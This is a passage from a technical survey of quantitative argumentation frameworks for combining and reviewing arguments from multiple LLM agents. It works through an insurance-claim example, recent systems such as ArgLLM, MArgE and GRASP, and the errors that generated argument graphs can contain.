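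In *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues accept that repetition can be effective in real debates but argue that an evaluation method should resist it. They have in mind people who repeat a point online under several false names. One of their principles requires a semantics to ignore an attacker whose content is already contained in other attackers that are at least as strong. If two attackers overlap only partly, the shared part should count once.

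Some systems address this by merging similar arguments, but merging can create new errors. Amgoud and colleagues give an example from an online debate about immortality. One person argues that nobody has ever lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to, barring dramatic medical discoveries. Another argues that everyone in history has died, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. A third replies that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This reply counters the second argument but not clearly the first, and a program that had merged the two would count the reply against both.

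In the insurance case, a careless merge might combine "photos show a burst pipe" with "photos show water on the floor". A later finding that the photographed pipe belongs to the flat upstairs would then also weaken the evidence of water. A reviewer can often tell whether two nodes should be merged by checking what each one cites. Two nodes that cite the same photo should probably count once, even if the agents worded them differently.

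### Four principles for comparing semantics

Different formulas give different strengths, so researchers compare them by *principles*, conditions that a formula may or may not satisfy. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, 2022) tested whether people's judgments comply with four of these principles, using short disputes with attacks but no supports or base scores.

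*Anonymity* means that an argument's strength depends on its place in the graph, not on its name or content. In one of the disputes, two historians disagree about whether a painter's only wife was Serbian or Polish, and both contradict Roger, who says the painter had several wives. In another, two detectives disagree about whether Carla killed someone with a pistol or a knife, and both contradict her son, who says she is innocent. The graphs have the same shape, so someone who follows anonymity ranks Roger's statement against the historians' just as they rank the son's against the detectives'. Anonymity also applies within a graph, so the two historians' statements should rank equally.

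*Independence* means that arguments with no chain of links between them don't affect each other. If two people disagree about whether Lady Gaga's dress was green or red, an argument about an award nomination shouldn't change how their statements compare.

*Void precedence* means that an argument with no attackers is stronger than any argument that has an attacker. In the chain where C attacks B and B attacks A, C is therefore stronger than both A and B.

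*Maximality* means that an argument with no attackers has the greatest possible strength. Vesic and colleagues suspect that this principle is too demanding for people, who may have their own reasons to doubt an argument even when nobody has attacked it.

Base scores change what some of these principles require:

| Principle | Graph with attacks only | QBAF |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Arguments in matching positions are equally strong. | They are equally strong if the base scores match too. |
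| Independence | Unconnected arguments make no difference. | The same. |
| Void precedence | Every unattacked argument beats every attacked one. | This can fail, because base scores and supports also count. |
| Maximality | An unattacked argument has strength 1. | An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. |

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both satisfy anonymity and independence. DF-QuAD violates void precedence in the insurance example, where the claim has an attacker but ends at 0.68, while the photos have none and stay at 0.60. This is not a defect in a QBAF, because an unattacked argument may still be weak, and a low base score can represent that.

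In experiments, a participant who gives an unattacked argument a middling rating violates maximality, but may be reasoning in a way that a QBAF could model, starting from a base score that the researchers' graph cannot represent. Vesic and colleagues propose testing whether graphs with initial weights model human reasoning better.

### What a strength of 0.68 adds and what it hides

Numerical strengths let a reviewer see how far an argument's base score could fall before the decision changes, which an attack graph does not show. Under DF-QuAD, the base score of C could fall from 0.7 to 0.25 before the insurer would stop paying, so a reviewer who has some doubts about C but considers it more likely right than wrong need not examine it further. Under quadratic energy, the limit is about 0.58, and C deserves a closer look.

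The margins are only as good as the base scores, and a base score can stand for quite different things. Amgoud and Ben-Naim mention the certainty of an argument's premises and the trustworthiness of its source. Potyka suggests using the source's track record:

base score = (t + t′) / (t + t′ + f + f′)

Here t and f are the numbers of times the source was right and wrong, and t′ and f′ are imaginary cases added to keep a short record from affecting the score too much. An expert who was right five times and wrong twice scores 0.67 with one imaginary case of each kind, and 0.56 with ten. Someone can at least check the record behind such a score, but a careless argument from a reliable source starts with the same score as a careful one.

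Systems built on language models more often ask a model for the score, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that rating an argument's strength is quite subjective. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a model choose a verbal label, which a program converts to a number. For an ordinary argument, "certain" becomes 0.95, "quite certain" 0.65 and "uncertain" 0.05. For the claim under review, "uncertain" becomes 0.50. Both conversions are defensible, because the low end of the scale means false for a claim but only worthless for an argument. However, a reviewer who saw only the numbers wouldn't guess that 0.05 and 0.50 came from the same label.

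The base score of the claim itself deserves the most suspicion. If a model initially rated the insurance claim "true", A would start at 0.95 and, without the reply, end at 0.76 under DF-QuAD, so the insurer would pay even though the objection outweighs the photos. If the model rated it "false", A would start at 0.05 and reach only 0.39 even with the reply. In both cases the model's initial rating outweighs the arguments, and no node in the graph explains that rating.

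When Ng and colleagues let GPT-4o mini score the claim instead of fixing its score at 0.5, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on average. But GPT-4o mini did nearly as well as the best version of their system on two of the three sets of claims when asked directly, without a graph, and better on the third, which was medical. The models that wrote the arguments were smaller and weaker, so the graph might contribute more in a newer system. Still, accuracy alone doesn't show that the visible arguments produced the answer. A designer who wants reviewers to rely on the graph has good reason to fix the claim's score at 0.5 and accept some loss of accuracy.

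The choice of semantics is even less visible. Amgoud and Ben-Naim propose a third, the Euler-based semantics, which satisfies all twelve of their principles. With the same four base scores and the reply included, it gives the insurance claim about 0.48. The reply lowers B only from 0.80 to 0.74. Three published formulas therefore give 0.68, 0.50 and 0.48 for the same dispute, and the insurer would refuse only under the Euler-based semantics.

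On two sets of claims, Ng and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy when the claim's base score was fixed at 0.5. When a model set the base score, DF-QuAD was more accurate by 3 to 6 percentage points. This is a reason to prefer DF-QuAD for checking facts with similar systems, but it is not evidence that the strengths it calculates match how convincing the arguments are.

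A final strength of 0.68 is not a 68% probability that a claim is valid, because no step in the calculation compares strengths with the outcomes of past claims. Turning a strength into a decision requires a threshold. Freedman and colleagues use 0.5, which they say they neither tested nor tuned. An insurer might want a higher threshold for a large payment that would be hard to recover, or a lower one for emergency repairs. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a middle band, so a claim can be labelled true, false or uncertain. With such a band, a person could review the 0.50 result from quadratic energy, which would otherwise trigger a payment by a margin of 0.002.

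Even a middle band can miss a deadlock. Suppose again that an agent adds D, the argument that the March report is about this flat, with the same base score as C. C and D attack each other, which left the whole case undecided in the attack graph. Under DF-QuAD, they weaken each other to 0.41, B ends at 0.47, and the claim ends at 0.56. The insurer pays even though two agents contradict each other about the fact that decides the case.

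Many systems can't represent this dispute because they allow only trees, in which every link leads towards the claim and none can run back to form a cycle. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) note in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* that a program can evaluate a graph without cycles in a single pass, while a cycle may stop the numbers from ever settling. If C and D both had base scores of 1, the standard procedure would switch both between 1 and 0 for ever. But a tree has to record the contradiction as an attack in one direction. If it keeps only D's attack on C, then C falls to 0.21, B recovers to 0.63 and the claim drops to 0.48. Whether the insurer pays then depends on which agent spoke last.

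## Building one graph from several agents

In the insurance example, the links and scores were in place from the start. A program that builds a graph from agents' own statements has to produce them, usually in five steps:

1. Each agent states its arguments.
2. A model assigns the links, deciding which arguments attack or support which others.
3. A program merges arguments that make the same point.
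4. A model gives each argument a base score.
5. A solver, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, computes the result.

The formal guarantees cover only step 5.

### One model arguing both sides

The simplest version is Freedman and colleagues' one-model system from the previous section, which they call an argumentative large language model (LLM), or *ArgLLM*. The program asks the model for one short argument that supports a claim and one that attacks it, and the model may answer "N/A" if it has nothing convincing. The requests also determine the links, since the program labels any argument written in reply to a request for an attack as an attack. This produces a graph of depth 1 with three nodes. For depth 2, the program asks for a supporter and an attacker of each of the two arguments, which makes seven nodes. The same model then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's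 strength.

One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, scored 0.85. The attacking argument scored 0.70, although it opened by mentioning a lack of precise historical records, which is closer to a disclaimer than a reason. The claim's final score was 0.75. If DF-QuAD produced that score, as it did in the main experiments, the claim must have started at about 0.71, and the two visible arguments raised it by about 0.04. Had it started at 0.5, the 0.15 difference between the arguments would have raised it only to 0.575.

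Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of inference, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. ArgLLMs were about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested the largest model, GPT-4o, only on MedClaim, where it scored 85% with chain-of-thought, 83% with the best ArgLLM, and 76% with the best ArgLLM that fixed the claim's base score at 0.5.

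One model writes both sides of an ArgLLM graph on request, and it would try to do the same for a claim that no agent doubted, so the graph doesn't record a disagreement.

### Three models and one graph

*MArgE*, by Ng and colleagues, collects arguments from several models. The main experiment used three small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-3 Mini). Each model separately writes up to three arguments about the claim and labels each one as supporting or attacking it. At depth 2, each model also writes up to three arguments about each of its first ones. The graph can therefore contain nine arguments at depth 1 and 36 in total at depth 2.

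A program then combines the three trees in one of two ways. *Simple union* attaches every argument to the shared claim and keeps duplicates. *Semantic merging* converts each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and merges arguments from different trees if their numbers are similar enough. A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, then rates each argument's relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, given the statement it addresses. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the claim counts as true if its strength is at least 0.5.

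The outside scorer keeps the models from grading their own work, but its scores are still hard to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compared people's ratings of arguments with repeated ratings by the same model. Agreement was low between people but high across a model's repeated ratings. A model's scores are therefore reproducible, but they can contain the same mistake every time.

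Ng and colleagues used the same three kinds of claims, again with 250 true and 250 false in each test set. The table gives accuracy at depth 1, in percent:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models alone | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the three | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Three separate graphs, then a vote; claim starts at 0.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
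| MArgE; claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Three separate graphs, then a vote; GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| MArgE; GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

The fairest test of combining the graphs compares MArgE's single graph with the three separate graphs. Both methods write and score arguments in the same way, but with separate graphs each model reaches its own verdict and the majority wins. The single graph did better in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Repeated runs typically varied by about one point, so the advantage is small but probably real. A plausible reason is that a majority vote ignores how strong each side's arguments were.

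MArgE also compares well with a debate in which two of the small models argue opposite sides for three rounds and GPT-4o mini judges. The debate's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first and which one defended the truth. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, it ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%. MArgE has no such roles, and it scored about 82% with the same two models. However, GPT-4o mini had to process about eight times as much text for MArgE, because it scored every argument separately.

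Ng and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim itself made the biggest difference, the 13 points mentioned earlier. Semantic merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered it by 1.2 points when the claim started at 0.5, and raised it by 0.9 when GPT-4o mini rated the claim. The effects of merging and depth are small enough that a designer can choose whichever version people find easiest to read.

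A more serious limitation for reviewers is that the models never receive one another's arguments, so the graph would probably lack replies such as argument C. Ng and colleagues mention adding debate between the models as a next step.

### Forecasts from agents with different sources

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, apply a similar method to predictions, using questions from the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Their framework has three types of agent:

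- An ArgLLM agent argues from what its model already knows.
- A RAG-ArgLLM agent first retrieves five news summaries, from either *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*, and draws on them when it writes its arguments. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.
- An RbAM agent writes no arguments. It treats each retrieved summary as an argument, and a model labels it as supporting the claim, attacking it or neither. RbAM stands for relation-based argument mining, which the same researchers had tested on ten datasets in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (2024).

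The RbAM agents reached at most 49% accuracy on the Good Judgment Open questions, possibly because news summaries seldom contain arguments. Gorur and colleagues left these agents out of the combined graphs, so the graphs contain arguments from only the other two agent types.

To combine the graphs, a program starts at the claim and works outwards. It puts two arguments in one cluster if their similarity score is at least 0.5 and they both attack, or both support, the same argument or cluster. The cluster takes over all its members' links, and its base score is the average or the maximum of theirs. This prevents the double counting described in the previous section. For example, if two agents cite the same photos, each with a base score of 0.6, the combined graph has one supporter with a base score of 0.6.

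The same procedure can bury an objection. Suppose three agents examine the insurance claim separately. All of them cite the photos, with a base score of 0.6, and the claim starts at 0.5. Each also raises an objection:

| Agent | Objection to paying | Base score | Claim in this agent's own graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The damage may be older than the policy, because damp takes months to show. | 0.2 | 0.70 |
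| 2 | The damage may be older than the policy, because old buildings are often damp. | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | The damage is older than the policy, because a report dated the damp to March. | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The objections attack the same claim in similar words, so the program could easily put them in one cluster. Their average is 0.4, and DF-QuAD gives

σ(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.60

The insurer pays, although it would have refused on agent 3's graph alone, so two further objections to paying have made payment more likely. Keeping the three objections separate would give 0.36, and using the maximum would give 0.40; the insurer would refuse in both cases. If the screen shows only one sentence per cluster, and that sentence comes from agent 1, the reviewer never learns that there is a March report.

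Averaging scores generally produced more accurate forecasts than taking the maximum, but the gains from combining agents were uneven. Gorur and colleagues report eight pairings of an ArgLLM agent running on Llama 3 with one running on another model, at depth 1 and with averaged scores. When the claim's starting score was fixed at 0.5, all eight pairs were less accurate than their better member. When a model set the starting score, two pairs beat both members, five equalled the better one and one fell short of it. Combining agents was riskier at depth 2, where one pair that read *The New York Times* scored 37%, although its members had scored 75% and 49% alone. The researchers suspect that irrelevant arguments in the second layer lowered the score.

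Adding a third agent often helped, though the three together didn't always beat the best one alone. The largest gains came from agents with different sources, but agents that read *The New York Times* generally produced much the same arguments as agents that read *The Guardian*.

### Accuracy is not reviewability

Better accuracy in these studies doesn't show that people can review the output, because none of the experiments involved people reading a graph, finding an error in it or changing a link. Freedman and colleagues said they planned human evaluations, and Ng and colleagues left them for future work.

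Choosing every setting for accuracy could make the graph harder to check. The two goals conflict, for example, when a model rates the claim itself. Leaving duplicates in the graph was slightly more accurate than merging them, but it gives the reviewer more to read. Averaging improved the forecasts but would have hidden agent 3's report.

The models in these experiments are also small or several generations old. Newer ones would surely write better arguments and get more claims right, but that wouldn't answer the question about reviewers either.

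### Letting agents answer one another

The systems described so far combine arguments after the agents have finished. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, let agents respond to one another while they build the graph. They had in mind a machine explaining its recommendation to a person, but the definition covers any number of agents. An *argumentative exchange* works as follows:

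1. Each agent has a private QBAF, with its own base scores and its own semantics. In the simplest setting, its stance on the claim is positive above 0.5, negative below 0.5 and neutral at exactly 0.5.
2. The shared graph starts with only the claim.
3. On its turn, an agent can add attacks or supports from its private graph, along with any new arguments they involve. The system records who added each link and when, and nobody can withdraw one.
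4. The other agents copy the additions into their private graphs and choose their own base scores for the new arguments.
5. The exchange ends when all stances agree or nobody has anything more to add.

An agent that always plays its strongest argument can miss a weaker one that would end a dispute. In one worked example, the machine initially rates a claim at 0.336 and the person rates it at 0.712. Later in the exchange, the person can either attack the machine's main objection with an argument of strength 0.6 or support an existing argument for the claim with one of strength 0.5. The attack would raise the machine's rating only to 0.42. The weaker argument raises it to 0.546, which puts both ratings above 0.5 and ends the dispute.

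This format could preserve argument C, because an agent that sees the March report in the shared graph can reply to it. The record also shows who replied and that the reply came later. But the shared graph has no base scores and computes no verdict. Two agents can finish with the same arguments and still disagree because they score them differently, and the reviewer can't see those scores. Publishing them next to the graph would show which argument the agents value differently.

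Rago and colleagues tested exchanges only in simulations, using randomly generated graphs. Each agent started with 15 of the 30 arguments in a debate, and the researchers ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting. The simulated person had a confirmation bias, which lowered the scores it gave to the machine's arguments. When the machine gave no weight to the new arguments it received, 18.8% of the disputes ended in agreement. The share rose to 42.2% when the machine gave each new argument a base score of 0.5, and to 55.5% when it gave each the maximum of 1.

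The machine agreed most often when it accepted whatever the person told it. The share of settled disputes in which the person adopted the machine's original stance fell from 79.3% to 20.4%. These simulated debates had no right answer, so we can't tell from the results whether the extra agreement was an improvement. When agents come to agree, a reviewer should check what changed their stances.

### Agreeing on what attacks what

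Argumentative exchanges assume that agents share a "lingua franca". If two agents both know arguments x and y, they must agree on whether x attacks y, supports it or does neither. Rago and colleagues left the practical effect of this assumption to later research. Gorur and colleagues similarly assume that no two arguments are linked by an attack in one agent's graph and by a support in another's. In the extended version of their paper, they prove that combining QBAFs always gives a valid QBAF. The proof depends on their assumption because a QBAF cannot contain the same link as both an attack and a support.

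People don't seem to satisfy the assumption. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, with two coders on each pair. They agreed on 76.6% of the pairs. At that rate, another expert would label two or three links differently in a graph of ten. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

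Changing the method of extracting links can affect the graph as much as changing the expert. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* extracted links from the same debates in two ways. One asked a model for the relation between two arguments, and the other also used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. With the prompt alone, 33% of the possible links were attacks and 46% were supports. Using the probabilities changed this to 46% attacks and 35% supports. The choice of method would therefore determine whether a reviewer saw more support or more conflict in the same debates.

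Some texts are easier to label. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) found that people could reliably tell supporting claims from attacking ones in essays, which is less surprising because a single author is trying to make one position clear. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) still calls it an open question how closely models can reproduce people's labels.

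Having models debate the links only partly solves the problem. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), debating every pair of arguments did no better than the strongest simpler method, while debating only the pairs the model was unsure about gave the best results. Human reviewers should probably look at those pairs first too.

When agents disagree over a link, there is often a reason that nobody has written down. Suppose a plumber has replaced the burst pipe. One agent counts this in favour of paying, because nobody replaces a sound pipe. Another counts it against, because the claimant removed the evidence before the insurer could inspect it. Their graphs can't be combined as they stand, but the combined graph can include "the pipe needed replacing" as an argument supporting payment and "the claimant removed the evidence" as a separate argument attacking it, so that the reviewer can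 examine both.

### Voting on links or recording who said what

When agents disagree about a link, a program can settle it by majority vote. Researchers proposed related methods for attack graphs long before language models. According to Gorur and colleagues, for example, Coste-Marquis and colleagues merged the agents' attack relations with as few edits as possible and then voted on the extensions.

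Suppose three agents all know arguments A, B and C from the original insurance dispute. Agents 1 and 2 think C defeats B, because a report on another flat is not evidence about this one. Agent 3 accepts that the report concerns another flat but thinks the damp came through the shared wall, so it doesn't think C attacks B.

| Link | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks A | yes | yes | yes |
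| C attacks B | yes | yes | no |

A majority vote keeps both links. The grounded extension is then {A, C}, so the insurer pays, and the merged graph looks the same as if all three agents had agreed. In agent 3's version, nothing attacks B, so the grounded extension is {B, C} and the insurer refuses. The decision depends on whether damp can pass through the wall. A surveyor could check this, but a reviewer looking at the merged graph would see no reason to ask.

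The system has to record that agent 3 considered C's attack on B and rejected it. Keeping every link that any agent proposed would lose this objection, because a union of the three graphs contains the attack just as the majority graph does. Once the rejection is recorded, the system could draw the link as disputed, compute the result with and without it, and flag the disagreement if the two results differ. Better still, it could ask agent 3 for its reason and add the shared wall to the graph as an argument.

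Names also help a reviewer spot implausible links. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, 17.8% of the attacks that the simple prompt found were by speakers on their own arguments, compared with 7.2% for the method that used probabilities. People sometimes change their minds, but if a speaker appears to attack their own case repeatedly, some of those links are probably mislabelled. This check doesn't apply to an ArgLLM, which is designed to write both sides.

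Attribution can also show whether the agents behind an argument all run on the same model. The formal rules do not use this information. In an argumentative exchange, changing who contributed which link does not change any agent's stance if the final graph stays the same, so only a reader can take the speakers into account.

Keeping everything makes the graph longer. A depth-2 MArgE graph with 36 arguments might take longer to read than the agents' original statements. Some systems remove arguments before anyone sees them. *ARGORA* (2026), for example, collects answers from several expert agents and later removes candidate arguments that are too similar to others. This leaves less to read, but a similarity score isn't enough to distinguish a repeated point from a similar one with better evidence.

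A program can shorten what it displays and still keep the full record. *GroundWork* (2026), which builds graphs from collections of documents, stores the arguments extracted from those documents in a layer that stays fixed. A second layer holds the judgements made during a particular inquiry, including judgements that an extraction was wrong. *GroundWork* also records the source of each part of the graph.

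The same arrangement would suit agents' statements, with the originals in the fixed layer and the merges in the other layer. In the example with three objections, the reviewer would see one cluster about old damp, open it, and find agent 3's March report beside two much weaker points. Splitting the cluster would lower the claim from 0.60 to 0.36, so the insurer would no longer pay.

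## Errors in generated graphs and how to catch them

A solver computes its verdict from whatever graph it receives, so a mistake in the graph goes straight into the verdict. In the insurance QBAF, the photos (P) support the claim (A), the March report (B) attacks it, and the reply that the report concerns another flat (C) attacks B. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.68, and the insurer pays at 0.5 or above. Suppose C is true and the insurer ought to pay. Any of five errors could make it refuse:

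| Error | Example | Claim's final strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | The graph is correct. | 0.68 |
| Malformed structure | C's link points to a node that doesn't exist, and the solver skips it. | 0.40 |
| Wrong link | The program records C as a support for B. | 0.33 |
| Missing argument | C never reaches the graph. | 0.40 |
| Distorted paraphrase | C becomes "the March report may concern another flat", and its base score falls to 0.2. | 0.48 |
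| Baseless score | C keeps its wording, but a model that hasn't seen the report scores it 0.1. | 0.44 |

An ordinary program can detect the malformed graph. The other errors all leave a graph that looks perfectly in order.

### How one wrong link reverses the verdict

Suppose the third agent wrote: "The March report does describe damp, but in another flat." A model now has to label the link from this statement to B. It gives too much weight to the first half, which agrees with B that there was damp in March, and records a support. B then gets stronger when it should get weaker:

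σ(B) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

σ(A) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.6) = 0.33

This is worse than leaving C out, because the reply now strengthens the objection it was meant to answer. A different semantics wouldn't have helped. Quadratic energy gives the claim 0.47, and in a plain attack graph nothing would attack B any more, so the grounded extension would exclude the claim.

Models are known to misread sentences like the third agent's. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* examined the mistakes of three strong models and traced the largest group, nearly 6,900 cases, to sentences built around words such as "but" and "although". In one, a speaker says they strongly support the Second Amendment but want to keep guns out of the wrong hands, and the model based its label on the first half. In about 433 other cases, the models reversed the speaker's position completely, mostly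 when a statement began with a word like "it" or "that" and the model failed to identify what the word referred to. Agents often write like this when they reply to one another, so a labelling model should at least be given the message that each reply answers.

### How often models mislabel links

Gorur, Rago and Toni (COLING 2025) found across ten datasets that general-purpose models with suitable prompts clearly beat the best earlier system, which used a smaller model. Newer models have been more accurate, but accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *A comprehensive study*, GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time when it only had to decide whether a statement was for or against a thesis, but 78.0% of the time when it could also answer that the statement was not an argument. The leading models' most common mistake in that second task was to see an argument in a neutral statement. The lower figure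 is probably the better guide for graph building, where many pairs of arguments are unrelated.

Both figures come from relating a statement to a thesis or topic, which may be easier than relating two arguments to each other. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human label for 74% of argument pairs, close to the 76.6% on which the human coders agreed. A small model already trained on eight earlier datasets matched only 21%, so a model that does well on old debates may still do poorly on a new one.

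Small error rates add up across a graph. If mistakes were independent, a graph with ten links would be entirely correct 43% of the time at 91.9% accuracy per link, and 8% of the time at 78.0%. Many wrong links don't change the verdict, but a reviewer should expect a graph of that size to contain at least one wrong link.

Some apparent mistakes are matters of opinion. In a small follow-up, an annotator re-examined 442 statements about abortion on which GPT-5.2 and the original labels differed. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline and sided with the model on 87, which left 355 real errors.

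*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on links drawn by human editors. The debate site iDebate pairs each point about a motion with a counterpoint, and 12 of its pages supplied 304 arguments in 152 pairs. Six models scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, from 0 to 1. True counterpoints averaged 0.756, and other arguments averaged 0.382. When a true counterpoint was compared with another argument, it scored higher about 83% of the time.

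Picking the counterpoint out of a whole page was harder. The counterpoint was the strongest attacker for 23.1% of points and among the top five for 67.4%. Several arguments on a page may contradict the same point, so ranking another one first is not always an error. But a program that kept only the strongest attack on each point would usually drop the rebuttal an editor had written for it.

### Missing arguments

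A model can't label a link between two arguments if either one was missed. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) found that a pipeline did much better when it was given the correct passages than when it had to find them itself, and concluded that finding passages is the main bottleneck, ahead of labelling. Systems that ask each agent to list its arguments separately avoid part of this problem.

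Omissions are especially harmful when the missing arguments are mostly from one side. The parliamentary study compared graphs of whole debates with graphs of model-written summaries. One provision asked the EU to continue its "Better Regulation" programme. In the graph of the full debate, the provision's strength was 0.47, which indicates slight opposition. A summary by Claude Haiku kept three supports and one attack, which raised the strength to 0.89. A summary by the larger Claude Sonnet kept six attacks, and the strength was 0.54. Across two debates, only 19% to 53% of provisions in the summaries' graphs had the same balance of support and opposition as in the full debate.

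Lost arguments may not explain the whole change, because a model also labelled the links and may have mislabelled some. One of the three "supports" in the Haiku summary was a speaker's remark that isolation is not an option and that the EU must ensure growth, which has little to do with regulation. It is still safer to build a graph only from the agents' own statements, not from a summary of them.

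### Asking a model to rank the arguments directly

Because a graph can be wrong in so many ways, a developer might prefer to show a model the whole dispute and ask which arguments are strongest. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* with four models that are now several generations old. They took 19 online debates with about 13 arguments each, removed the links between arguments, and asked the models to rank the arguments. They then compared the models' rankings with those that QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD, computed from the original graphs.

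With a plain prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. The models did worse on the two long acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* than on the short one.

A low correlation with QuAD's ranking isn't always the model's fault. QuAD gave every argument the same starting score of 0.5, so a model that marked down a silly argument would have moved away from the ranking treated as correct. The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing any of the links between them, Llama 3's best correlation on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

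Misra and colleagues instead tested whether models agree with one another. Six newer models ranked the arguments in 300 machine-written debates, and any two models disagreed about the order of roughly a third of argument pairs. They placed one argument, in favour of requiring warrants for police searches, anywhere from 5th to 20th out of 20. Explaining the intended standard to the models reduced disagreement slightly in one type of debate but raised it to 47% of pairs in the other, which is close to chance.

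The alternative that Misra and colleagues propose, also called GRASP, limits the models to scoring attacks between pairs. A fixed formula then computes each argument's strength s:

sⱼ = (1 + β Σₖ Dₖⱼ sₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ sᵢ)

Wᵢⱼ is how strongly argument i attacks argument j, and Dₖⱼ is how strongly argument k defends j by attacking j's attackers. The constants α and β set the weight of attack and defence. Attackers increase the denominator and defenders increase the numerator, and the program repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing. Disagreement fell to 19% of pairs. Five of the six models now ranked the warrant argument first, and the sixth ranked it second.

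This is good evidence that models judge single links more consistently than whole debates, but it doesn't show that the rankings are right, because models can share a mistake, as Kohli's nine judges did. GRASP's rankings also follow the total attack on each argument almost perfectly (a correlation of about −0.96), so the models mostly agree about which arguments are attacked most.

Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent graphs. For one debate, some models gave at least a slight attack score to more than 95% of possible links, and others to only 50–65%. When Misra and colleagues drew only the strong attacks, the graphs were visibly different. The better reason to prefer links is that a reviewer can check them one at a time, which isn't possible with a bare rank such as 17th.

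### Checking a graph in layers

Many systems have a second model review the graph. In *CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), a "creator" adds detail to human-annotated graphs of 402 student essays, and a "reviewer" sends back anything it finds wrong. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the graphs at first and 91.3% within five rounds. The accepted graphs kept nearly all the links that people had annotated, but only 67.1% of their links were in the annotation. Some of the added links were sensible ones that the annotators had left implicit, and the researchers liked most of the changes in the ten essays they read closely. Still, the reviewer's approval is limited evidence that a graph is correct.

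In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), the same researchers later measured how reliable such a reviewer is. They took 112 short texts with human-annotated graphs of three to ten nodes and used a program to create 404 damaged graphs, each with one defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every damaged and undamaged graph three times.

| Defect | Damaged graphs | Found at least once | Found all three times |
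|---|---|---|---|
| Required field removed | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to something that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Supports that run in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The reviewer also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%) and gave different verdicts on identical input for 6.2%. If one graph in twenty were damaged, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. An ordinary program finds all four defects every time, raises no false alarms, and takes about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

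The high detection rates apply only to malformed structure. The researchers did not test the reviewer on wrong links, missing arguments, distorted paraphrases or baseless scores. It might struggle with wrong links, because it objected more often to correct graphs that contained exceptions (premises that block an argument), and in some cases it had mistaken the exception for a support.

Bąba and Chudziak propose giving each check to the cheapest method that can do it reliably:

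1. *Exact checks.* A program looks for missing fields, duplicate identifiers, broken links and cycles, and confirms that the text of each statement occurs in the source.
2. *A solver.* It blocks any graph it can't evaluate, and flags a graph whose main claim comes out defeated or undecided.
3. *Model review.* A model judges whether the graph matches the meaning of the text. Several models debate the point only if the system is unsure.
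4. *People.* They decide whatever is still unresolved.

The division of labour makes sense, but the experiment covered only the exact checks and the model reviewer. The checks would also need some changes for disputes between agents. An essay's author wants the main claim to survive, so its defeat suggests an error in the graph. But an insurance claim may deserve to fail, and flagging every refusal would put more scrutiny on refusals than on approvals. A check for cycles should cover only supports. If it also covered attacks, it would throw out the contradiction between C and D over which flat the report describes, which the reviewer needs to see.

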